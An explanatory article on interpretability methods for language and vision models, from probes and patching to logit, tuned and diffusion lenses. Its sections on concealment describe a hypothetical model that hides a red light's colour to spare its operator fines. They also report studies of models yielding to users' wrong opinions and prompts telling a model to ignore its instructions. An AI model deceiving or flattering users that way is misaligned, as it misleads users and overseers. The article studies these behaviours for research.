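# What language and vision models say, and what their internal representations encode

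## Outputs, activations and the difference between encoding and using

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. A vision model takes in an image's pixels and scores the things the image might show. A vision-language model combines the two and uses words to answer questions about images. People mostly judge these systems by their final answers, but a model computes its answer in stages. Each stage produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can save and examine.

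In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Its methods can reveal an output-representation gap, which is a measured difference between what a model outputs and what researchers can read from its activations. For instance, a model might call a red traffic light green while its activations still separate red lights from green ones. How much researchers can conclude from such a gap depends on where in the network they looked and what they did there.

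### From a question to a word

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, networks that process text in parallel columns, one for each piece of the input. The first step is to split the text into these pieces, called tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The question "What colour means stop?" has perhaps five. A table inside the model then supplies a vector for each token, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each vector has 4,096 entries.

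These vectors pass through the layers in order, and each layer performs two operations. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "stop" can take in something from "colour". A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both operations add their results to the existing vector, a rule that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally and that comes down to

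h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention result + feed-forward result.

The residual stream is the running vector at each position. Layers only add to it, so the vector after layer 20 is the token's original vector plus everything the first 20 layers added at that position. Layer 5's contribution remains part of the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. In most research on language models, an activation is this vector at one layer and one position. Five tokens and 32 layers give 160 activations of 4,096 numbers each, or 655,360 numbers in total.

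The answer comes only from the last position. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole question. After the last layer, the output head, a single large matrix, multiplies the vector at that position to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary held three words, with scores of 4 for "red", 1 for "green" and −1 for "blue", the probabilities would be about 95%, 5% and under 1%. The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

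This last step discards a lot of information. The model has computed 655,360 numbers, but the user receives only "red" and can't tell whether "green" was a close second or what the intermediate vectors contained. Some methods, such as the logit lens, try to recover part of this information by applying the output head to an earlier layer.

### From a picture to visual tokens

A vision encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into activations. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual method. The encoder cuts the image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each of these patches is a list of 768 numbers, which a learned matrix converts into a vector. The encoder also adds a code for the patch's position, since otherwise nothing would distinguish the top lamp of a traffic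 light from the bottom one.

The patch vectors go through transformer layers much like those of a language model, except that every patch can exchange information with every other. The encoder produces one activation per patch, which reflects both the patch and its surroundings. An image classifier adds little to this encoder. It passes a vector that summarises the whole picture to an output head with one score per class, such as "traffic light" or "street sign".

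Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, describe the common design of a vision-language model as a vision encoder joined to a large language model by a bridge module, often just a few extra layers. The bridge converts the patch activations into vectors of the length the language model works with, and these enter the model alongside the words of the user's question. A visual token is a patch's activation used this way, in the place of a word's vector, though Vo uses the term for the encoder's own outputs, before the bridge. Some designs keep the visual vectors out of the text sequence and give the language model additional attention layers that draw on them. In either design, the probability of the next word depends on the picture as well as the text.

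Information about a lamp's colour has to pass through several stages of the model to reach the answer. It could be easy to recover from the vision encoder but hard to recover from the visual tokens. Or the visual tokens could carry it, but attention might never move it to the last position, which the output head uses to predict the next token. A claim that a model "encodes" the colour is therefore incomplete without the location.

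### Reading an activation and changing it

Write h for one activation. The simplest way to read it is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property they have chosen. A linear probe for "the light is red" has the form

probability of red = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If h were just (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h + b would be 1.5 and the probability about 0.82. To find w and b, researchers run the model on many labelled photographs and save h at one layer. They fit the probe to part of this collection and test it on the rest, without changing the model.

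Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note the premise behind probing, which is that a network's layers transform the information in its input but add no new information about it. The redness of the lamp was already in the pixels, so a successful probe shows that the network has put it, or kept it, in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

Researchers often grade probes and other detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. (ROC-AUC is short for the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots hits against false alarms as the cut-off moves.) Suppose a probe for red lights scores five photographs. The three showing red lights receive 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two showing green lights receive 0.6 and 0.2. The red light scores higher in five of the six red-green pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC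 is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC measures only how well the probe ranks cases. With a cut-off at 0.5, this probe would get two of the five photographs wrong. ROC-AUC also doesn't account for how rare positive cases are, so a detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when nearly every case is negative.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to do without the list of properties. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain the problem it addresses: individual units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the network packs in more features than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rebuilds h from a large learned dictionary of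 directions:

rebuilt h = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · (h − b_dec) + b_enc) + b_dec.

The inner part computes a strength for each dictionary entry, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The outer part adds up the remaining entries in proportion to their strengths. Training rewards a close match between h and its rebuilt version, though the match is never exact. It also penalises the total strength, so that only a few of the many thousands of entries are active for any one input. Ideally, one entry is active on red lamps and little else. A person or another model gives it the label "red lamp" after inspecting the inputs that activate it.

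Two further operations change the activation and let the model carry on from there. Steering adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a strength α:

h becomes h + αv.

The vector may be a probe's w, or the average activation on red lights minus the average on green ones. A negative α pushes the other way. Patching replaces the activation with one from another run and compares the outputs:

effect = output with h replaced − output without the replacement.

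Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe activation patching as three runs. In the clean run, the model processes a photograph of a red light and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes the same photograph retouched to green. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation with its value from the clean run. Suppose the score for "red" minus the score for "green" is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and patching at layer 15 brings it to +2. Patching that one activation has restored three quarters of the difference. Ferrando and colleagues caution that some replacement values, such as zeros or random noise, push activations outside the network's normal range, so the result may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. The same concern applies to steering with a very large α.

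### Four claims about one red light

A vision-language model might be shown a photograph of a red traffic light, asked "What colour is the light?", and answer "Green." For the same photograph, a probe trained on other photographs at layer 20 of the language model might give red a probability of 0.97. This result is direct evidence only that the activations encode the colour. Reporting that the model knew the light was red and said otherwise would also imply that the model uses this information, believes that the light is red, and conceals it.

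An activation encodes information if some stated method can recover the information from it. *Readout Representation* (2025) formally defines h as representing s if the readout method, applied to h, returns s, regardless of what the network later does with h. Evidence for encoding requires a probe that succeeds on new photographs and some reason to think it recovers the property in its label. On most traffic lights the red lamp is at the top, so a probe for red lights may detect only that the top lamp is lit. Photographs of horizontal signals would help distinguish the two, and there are more general tests of whether a probe's success is good evidence of encoding. Some philosophers require more than encoding before they call a state a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that the state carry information and that the system be able to exploit it. *Use and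 usability* (2026) questions whether information formatted for a hypothetical decoder qualifies if the rest of the system never receives it.

Testing the second claim, that the model uses the information, requires an intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish everything an observer could decode from what later computations use. To test for use, researchers could subtract the red direction at layer 20 and see whether the answer changes. Suppose "green" had a probability of 60% in the ordinary run and has 95% after the subtraction. Then the model was using the information about red in the ordinary run, but something else outweighed it. If the probability stays at 60%, the model may not have used the information, at least for this question. Use is always relative to some output. The same model might correctly answer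 "Yes" to "Should the car stop?", and that answer might well depend on the information about red.

If subtracting the red direction leaves the answer unchanged, that is weak evidence that the model made no use of it, because later layers can partly compensate for the missing contribution. Hu and colleagues stress that a changed answer shows that a component matters, but not what it does. The red direction might feed a computation about the state of the junction, or it might do little more than raise the score of the word "red" at the output head. In the first case, but not the second, subtracting the direction should also change the answer to "Should the car stop?", while the answer to "How many lamps are there?" should stay the same.

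Whether the model believes that the light is red depends partly on what "belief" means, and researchers disagree about that. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like, all of them matters of degree. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to be right. It should be coherent, so that "the light is red" and "the light is not red" receive opposite labels and rewording makes no difference. It should be uniform, so that one way of decoding works for both lamp colours and capital cities. And the model should use it to guide behaviour as a belief would. A probe applied only to traffic lights cannot show uniformity, however confident its outputs are. Registering red also differs from judging that the light is red. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), belief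 is distinctive because its standard of correctness is truth. An activation that only tracks whether there is red somewhere in the scene is not mistaken when the lamp is green and a red car stands behind it.

The rival approach ignores activations. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behaviourist test, close to one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes whatever it consistently states when asked directly. By that test, a model that answers "Green" every time believes that the light is green, whatever a probe finds. Collecting more data will not settle which definition to use. Herrmann and Levinstein argue for looking inside the model largely on practical grounds. Paying people for accuracy can get honest forecasts out of them. A model cannot be paid, but its internal states are completely open to inspection. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is more permissive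 and accepts any one of several criteria, including that the model did well in training on texts where success required taking the statement as true. That criterion suits "red means stop" better than it suits the colour of one lamp in one photograph.

Claims of concealment require the most evidence. Carson holds in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that a lie must be a statement the speaker believes is false, or at least does not believe is true, so a charge of lying assumes something about what the speaker believes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a psychological definition to language models, defining deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Showing deception in this sense requires separate evidence of intention and behaviour. Philosophers dispute whether lying requires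 an intention to deceive, as *Lying and Deception* notes, but it is hard to make sense of hiding something without an aim.

Evidence that the model aims to conceal the colour would have to come from how its answer varies. Suppose it answers "Red" when the question comes alone and "Green" when the prompt adds that its operator pays a fine for every red light the car has run. If removing the information about the fine from the activations also brought "Red" back, that would begin to look like concealment. Without evidence of this kind, ordinary error explains the answer at least as well: the colour may have been lost between layer 20 and the output head, or the model may have learned from its training captions that moving cars appear with green lights. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) classes ordinary errors as not deceptive and treats a contradiction alone as insufficient evidence. A model could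 also conceal the colour without naming the wrong one, for example by answering "I can't make out the light". On the same criteria, though, withholding is deceptive only where the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a false impression, so a model that openly declined to say would not meet them.

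## Decoding layers into words

The logit lens applies a model's own output head to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring words. Unlike a probe, it needs no training, and researchers don't have to choose a property to look for. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, these words moved more or less steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

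### The logit lens in four steps

The first step is to save the activation h at some layer, usually at the last position. The second is to normalise it, which means rescaling its numbers to a standard size, as the model itself does just before the output head. Next, researchers multiply the result by the output head. Finally they turn the scores into probabilities with softmax and read off the top words. With W for the output head,

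lens scores at layer l = W · Norm(h at layer l).

Belrose and colleagues write the model's real output in a way that makes the approximation plain:

final scores = W · Norm(h at layer l + everything the later layers add).

The logit lens sets the last term to zero. It gives the output the model would have if its remaining layers added nothing.

Take an invented model with four layers, activations of just two numbers, and a vocabulary of three words: "red", "green" and "the". Its prompt contains false examples: "Stop: green. Go: red. Stop: green. Go: red. Stop:". The right next word is "red". Suppose the output head gives "red" a score of twice the first number, "green" twice the second, and "the" minus the sum of the two. After layer 2, the activation at the last position is (3, 1). To normalise it, divide both numbers by the square root of their mean square, √((9 + 1)/2) ≈ 2.24, which gives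 (1.34, 0.45). The scores are then 2.68 for "red", 0.89 for "green" and −1.79 for "the", and softmax turns them into 85%, 14% and 1%. The same arithmetic at every layer gives:

| Layer | Activation | "red" | "green" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1) | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| 3 | (4, 3) | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| 4 | (4, 12) | 14% | 85% | 1% |

The user sees only "green", but the lens shows that "red" led at layers 2 and 3. The last layer, layer 4, added (0, 9), which increased the support for "green" and left the first number, which supports "red", at 4.

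A real model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries. Researchers usually apply the lens at every position as well as every layer. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual display, a grid of layers and positions in which each cell shows the top token and a number such as its probability. A word's rank can be informative long before the word comes first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model that processes the sequence A B C A B. The correct next token, C, might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer.

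The words decoded from the earliest layers have little to do with the question. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that these layers rank frequent words highest, as layer 1 of the invented model does with "the", and that later layers revise most of these guesses. How early a prediction settles also depends on the task. Grammatical words like "of" settle early, while recalled facts take more layers.

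### The tuned lens

The plain lens relies on every layer storing its results in the format the output head uses, and some models are far from meeting this condition. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two openly available language models, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. For text ending in "Stop:", the top word would then be the colon. On a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, another open model, the lens produced no sensible predictions before layer 21.

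When the lens fails in this way, the layers may still hold information about the next word. If layer 2 of the invented model stored its two numbers in the opposite order, (1, 3) in place of (3, 1), the lens would return "green" at 85%, even though a later layer could swap the numbers back without losing information. Belrose and colleagues measured this problem in real models and called it representational drift. The further apart two layers are, the less similar the statistics of their activations. A few entries with very large variation, unevenly spread across the layers, make the problem worse.

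The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer before it applies the output head:

tuned lens scores at layer l = W · Norm(A·h + b).

Each layer l has its own square matrix A and vector b. Multiplying by A and adding b is called an affine map. In the swapped example, A would exchange the two numbers and b would be zero. To find A and b, researchers run the unchanged model on a large body of text and adjust the map until the lens's probabilities at that layer match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. They measure the mismatch in bits with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more.

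A tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final output rather than the correct next word. Training therefore doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks, as it can with a probe trained on true answers. But it can teach the lens to predict what later layers will do. If those layers nearly always convert a certain pattern into a certain word, the lens may return that word at a layer where the model has computed only the pattern.

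The correction generally works. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the plain lens systematically gave some words too much probability and others too little. Averaged over many texts, this bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from the same family, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The tuned lens had much less of this bias and predicted the next word better at every layer. A lens trained on one model also worked well on a chat model made from it by further training.

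Belrose and colleagues then tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in an activation whose removal most changed the lens's output, and removed the same directions from the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is evidence that the model uses the information the lens decodes. But the test measured the effects of whole directions, averaged over many texts, so it doesn't establish that a particular word decoded by the lens caused a particular answer.

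### False examples and the middle layers

In the invented model, the right answer ranks first at an earlier layer but not at the last. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for this pattern in real models in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave each model up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, followed by a new case. The examples had correct labels in one version of the prompt and consistently wrong labels in another, so that every favourable film review might be labelled "negative". The study covered 11 models and 14 datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment and sorting news by topic.

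As the researchers expected, false examples lowered the accuracy of the final answers. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with false examples than with true ones. The logit lens showed that accuracy was similar in both cases up to about layer 13. After that "critical layer", accuracy kept rising with true examples but fell with false ones, a decline that Halawi and colleagues call overthinking.

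Removing all layers after the sixteenth raised GPT-J's accuracy on false prompts from 37% to 48% and lowered its accuracy on true ones by less than two points. Removing only the late attention helped almost as much, while removing only the late feed-forward networks made hardly any difference. The errors therefore probably came from attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention operation. Five late heads, picked out using a toy dataset, attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case. These heads raised the score of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the true one. Setting the five to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average across the 14 datasets, whereas zeroing five random heads barely helped. In prompts where only half the labels were false, the gap shrank by about 15%.

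To test whether the model had only learned that the labels had new meanings, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" on one set of film reviews. Predictions decoded from the middle layers had been more accurate than chance with the original words, but were not with the letters. The meaning of the labels mattered, so the middle layers were not simply decoding an arbitrary code.

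These results are good evidence that late layers can push a model away from a right answer, but weaker evidence that the middle layers had the right answer. With the late layers removed, GPT-J still scored 48% on false prompts against 64% on true ones, so 16 points of the original 28-point gap remained. The gain from removing layers was also much smaller in two other models, at 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5. Decoding from an earlier layer beat the final output in every model tested, but stopping at the critical layer also helped on most datasets when all the examples were true, so some of the effect is unrelated to false examples.

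The tuned lens made it possible to repeat the experiment on models where the plain lens fails. In BLOOM and two sizes of GPT-Neo, on a task about the relation between two sentences, Belrose and colleagues found that accuracy with false examples peaked at 40 to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. They also tried to use the lens's predictions across layers to detect malicious prompts that told Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. A detector built only on normal prompts separated normal from malicious prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but its ROC-AUC was only about 0.7 on some others. A detector that used the middle layer's raw activations, without decoding them into words, did at least as well on nearly all nine tasks.

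### When the right answer never takes the lead

Later experiments support one part of the overthinking account, that late components carry a rule from the examples to the answer. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums with one added to every result, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and asked for 3+3. After 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B, a Google model, followed the false rule in 86% of cases. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six late attention heads with the outputs those heads had produced on ordinary sums, the model returned to ordinary addition in 100% of cases. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The rest of the network therefore still contained the information needed for the ordinary answer. If the user wants the new rule, however, the late override is correct, because the answer should be 7 rather than an early layer's 6.

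False examples can still mislead current models. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught models pseudoscientific rules through consistent worked examples, with hints in the text that each rule was only a private theory or similar, then asked questions that called for the real rule. Among the answers that followed either rule, 55% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the real one. For five other recent models, the share ranged from 14% to 45%. In a small model, Qwen3-4B, the researchers searched the last third of the layers for units that the examples activated and that favoured the false answer. Resetting the top 50 to their values without the examples raised the real answer's margin by only about 0.07. Resetting random units had an even smaller effect, but the 0.07 shift still leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

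A user's mistaken opinion can have a different effect from false examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put statements like "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user in 64% of cases on average, and it made almost no difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor. To see when this happened inside the model, the researchers applied the logit lens at each layer and computed

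decision score of an option = (its score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score),

which is 1 for the leading option and 0 for the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right option nor the user's was strongly ahead in the first ten layers. Without the opinion, the right option pulled ahead from about layer 16. With it, the user's option did so instead, and by about layer 19 it dominated.

In the second case, the right option never had a strong lead. *When Truth Is Overridden* still calls this an override of learned knowledge, which is true only in the sense that the same model answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion. The opinion seems to have stopped the right answer from forming, so cutting off the late layers, which helped GPT-J, would do little to recover it here.

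When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the lens can also track the answer as the reasoning proceeds. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a tuned lens for each of three open models. They divided each written chain of reasoning into ten parts. At each point, they took the score of the answer suggested by a user or an authority and subtracted the score of the answer the model gave with no suggestion. Before the first word of reasoning, the suggested answer already scored higher at the last layer. This difference could shrink or grow during the reasoning, so the initial scores did not determine the final answer. When a "Stanford professor" proposed a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned an originally correct answer in 84% of cases if it had to answer at once, and in 21% if it reasoned first.

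*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) also uses differences between two words' scores, here to track how models count the letters in a word. It applies the lens before and after the attention operation in each layer to find the operation at which the correct count's score falls relative to a competing answer's.

### Naming the contents of an image model

The same trick works on an image classifier, whose output head has one row for each class. In 2023 Vilas and colleagues projected the activations of vision transformers onto these class rows:

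class scores for patch i at layer l = W(classes) · Norm(h of patch i at layer l).

For a street photograph, this projection ranks labels such as "traffic light" for every patch at every layer, while the classifier itself outputs a single ranking for the whole picture. Vilas and colleagues found that patches develop class-specific activations as they pass through the layers, with help from the surrounding patches, and that the projection can pick out the parts of an image that matter for a class. The projection can only return labels the classifier already has, so it cannot return "red light" at any layer if the classifier has no class for it.

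CLIP, an OpenAI model, isn't limited to a fixed list of classes. It is trained on captioned pictures to bring each picture's vector closer to its caption's vector, so any text can serve as a label. Because the residual stream is a sum, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) could split CLIP's final image vector into separate contributions from each attention head and each patch. They then looked at one head's contributions over many pictures. From a large pool of short descriptions, they chose the one whose vector accounted for the most variation, removed that part, and repeated the search on what was left. The descriptions chosen for some heads were nearly all about shape, and those for others were about location. The method describes what a head adds directly to the output, but not what it passes to later layers.

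Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the visual tokens in a vision-language model and found that words for the objects in a picture become easier to read from its patches in the later layers. VELens, a later method, also builds on the logit lens.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that the logit lens greatly understates how much of a picture is readable as language. It compares every activation with the rows of the output head, which suit the last layer, and those rows stand for isolated tokens. A better comparison, on their view, is with the activations of words in the middle of real sentences. Their procedure begins with nearly three million picture captions, which they run through the language model without any images. For each word, they store activations from eight layers, along with the caption it came from. Then they take a visual token at any layer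 and compute its cosine similarity with each stored activation:

similarity = (h · r) / (length of h × length of r).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The five closest matches, with their captions, describe the patch. In a picture of a church tower, for example, one patch matched the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

The researchers tried the method on 15 models. Nine of these each paired one of three vision encoders with one of three language models, and the researchers trained only the bridge between them. The other six were existing vision-language models. To grade the descriptions, they showed GPT-5 the picture with a box around the patch and its neighbours and asked whether any of the five words fitted. They compared 1,020 of GPT-5's answers with human answers and found substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa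 of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The embedding lens in the table is an older method that compares an activation with the vectors the language model assigns to its input words.

| Lens | Share of visual tokens with a fitting word, all 15 models | Pattern across layers in the nine trained combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | 32% | 34–62% with the language model OLMo, under 20% with Qwen2 |
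| Logit lens | 24% | Under 25% at lower layers, 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 with OLMo |
| LatentLens | 68% | Mostly 60–85% at every layer, down to about 53% at the last for some OLMo versions |

A tuned lens did no better than the plain one on visual tokens. Among the six existing models, LatentLens's share ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for two much larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. LatentLens still outperformed the older lenses on all six.

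The stored activations also suggest why the older lenses miss so much. Visual tokens at the start of the language model most resembled words as represented in its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than the input vectors for the same words. The bridge seems to deliver image patches in a form that text takes only after several layers of processing. The pattern held even with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text.

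A patch counts toward the 68% if at least one of its five words fits, and that word may name something elsewhere in the picture or an idea connected with the patch. For a patch that shows a red lamp, "street" could count. The captions also limit what the method can return, although on three of the combinations a random 1% of the stored activations gave 67%, compared with 72% for the full set. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the contents of these descriptions affect the model's answers, so the 68% measures only encoding.

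### From a word to a belief

All these methods return the nearest entry in a fixed collection of tokens, classes or captions, even when no entry expresses what the activation represents. Single tokens are especially crude. One of the language models receives "belfry" as three tokens, "b", "elf" and "ry", and no token means "the lamp on the left is the one that counts". *PatchLens* adds that information a model relies on may never appear among the top words, so a word's absence from the lens is poor evidence that the layer lacks the information. Written descriptions of activations can be longer than a word, but they need separate checks.

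A second difficulty is that a lens built on a language model's output head predicts the next word, as the head does. When a picture contained the printed word "couch", LatentLens matched the patch to "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", which is a reasonable continuation but doesn't describe what the patch shows. Similarly, in text, a high score for "green" after "The light is not" is consistent with the model representing the light as red.

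Belrose and colleagues give a precise reason not to interpret the plain lens's sequence of words across layers as the model gradually forming a belief. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict, because the observer could then bet against the agent and profit on average. The plain lens gives certain words too little probability at layer after layer until the end of the network, so anyone who knew the bias could win such bets. The tuned lens removes most of the bias, and with it this objection, but its output is still a forecast of the model's next word, which can be accurate without being something the model believes.

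Halawi and colleagues conjectured that a misled model knows the right answer but outputs the wrong one. Their lens results meet part of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for belief, because the middle layers were more accurate than the output and the model decodes its own output from the directions the lens reads. The standard also requires coherence, which would need a separate test that puts the same false examples before oppositely worded questions.

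## Turning an image model's layers back into pictures

Words can name what an activation represents, but a list of words leaves out how the parts fit together. If a lens applied to a photograph of a junction returns "traffic light", "red" and "car", we can't tell which lamp is lit or whether the lamp or the car is red. A picture has to show these details. It also has to fill in every pixel, even where the activation holds no information, so some of what it shows may come from the drawing method.

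### Searching for an image that matches

Feature inversion starts from a saved activation and searches for an image that reproduces it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied it to a close copy of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Their search begins with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image x to reduce

‖h(x) − h(target)‖² / ‖h(target)‖² + λ · penalty(x).

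The first term measures how far the activation of x is from the saved one. The penalty grows when pixel values are extreme or change abruptly between neighbours, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the search tends to produce something like noise, because many unnatural images have almost the same activation as the photograph.

The search recovered nearly the original photograph from the first few layers, and fuzzier versions from later convolutional layers (those that slide small filters across the image). The last layer holds only the 1,000 class scores, and from it the search recovered parts of the object but not their arrangement. The reconstruction of a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos at different positions and sizes. The classifier responded to all these images in practically the same way as to the original.

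Much of the inverted images' realism came from the penalty, which also made them match the target less closely. At the last layer, they missed the target by 8.5% of the average distance between two photographs' scores. With a penalty 100 times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled natural ones.

Later researchers trained a second network to reconstruct the picture in one pass. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) recovered colours and rough contours even from a classifier's predicted class probabilities. The full list of probabilities therefore contains information about the picture that is missing from the top label.

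In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues applied this approach to the vision encoders used in current vision-language models. They trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs to reconstruct each one from the encoder's last layer, and compared SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP2. The two share an architecture, but SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were significantly closer to the originals at all four image sizes. The difference in training objectives is the most likely reason, although SigLIP2 was also trained on captions in more languages.

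The same study looked at how the encoder stores colour. The researchers took photographs, swapped the red and blue channels in copies of them, and searched for a single matrix Q that would turn the activations of each original into those of its copy:

h(patch in the swapped photograph) ≈ Q · h(patch in the original).

Q had to preserve lengths and undo itself when applied twice, as a colour swap does. Multiplying every patch's activation by Q changed the colours of the reconstructed picture in the expected way. The encoder therefore represents colour in a simple form that is the same across patches. The experiment does not test whether a language model attached to the encoder would use this information to answer a question about a red lamp.

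### Drawing the layers of a text encoder

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step, guided by vectors that describe what to draw. In a text-to-image model, these vectors come from a text encoder, a transformer that processes the prompt. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, stop the text encoder at an intermediate layer, apply the normalisation that normally follows the last layer, and let the diffusion model draw the result:

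picture at layer l = Diffusion(Norm(h at layer l)).

This is the logit lens with a diffusion model in place of the output head. Here h includes the vectors for every token in the prompt. The method needs no training, so unlike a tuned lens, it cannot learn to predict what later layers will do. The pictures were meaningless without the normalisation.

The researchers applied the lens to two open models, Deep Floyd and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They drew every fourth layer four times, each time from different noise. Human annotators and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then answered some 66,560 questions about the pictures, such as whether a given object appeared in the right colour. The main results cover only prompts that the full model drew correctly. In Deep Floyd, whose text encoder has 24 layers after the input, more complex prompts took longer to come out right:

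| Prompt | Example | Layers where correct pictures emerged |
|---|---|---|
| One object | "A cow" | 4–16 |
| One object with a colour | "A yellow dolphin" | 16–20 |
| Two objects with colours | "A pink snail and an orange donut" | 20–24 |

Pictures from the early layers often contained the things named in the prompt but related them incorrectly. For a prompt that included a raccoon and a blue rocket, the intermediate pictures contained a raccoon, a rocket and some blue, but the rocket was blue only at the final layer. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. A lens that returned the words "cake" and "cloud" would not have shown this difference. Toker and colleagues call the early representations a "bag of concepts".

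Knowledge of rare things also built up gradually. Common animals such as the kangaroo could appear by layer 8. For rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, the pictures from Deep Floyd's layers first showed some animal, then a mammal, and the right species appeared mostly near the top. In Stable Diffusion's encoder, however, the first meaningful picture already looked much like the final animal.

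The model's failures matter most for the gap between output and representation. When the model failed on prompts with one coloured object or a simple spatial relation, an earlier layer had produced a correct picture about 80% of the time. This resembles the overthinking that Halawi and colleagues found in language models. But the comparison favours the earlier layers, because a correct picture from any one of them was enough, while the final layer had only one chance. The annotators were also told to be generous in saying yes. On rare animals and famous people, an early success followed by failure was very uncommon, so the encoder had probably never retrieved the information in those cases.

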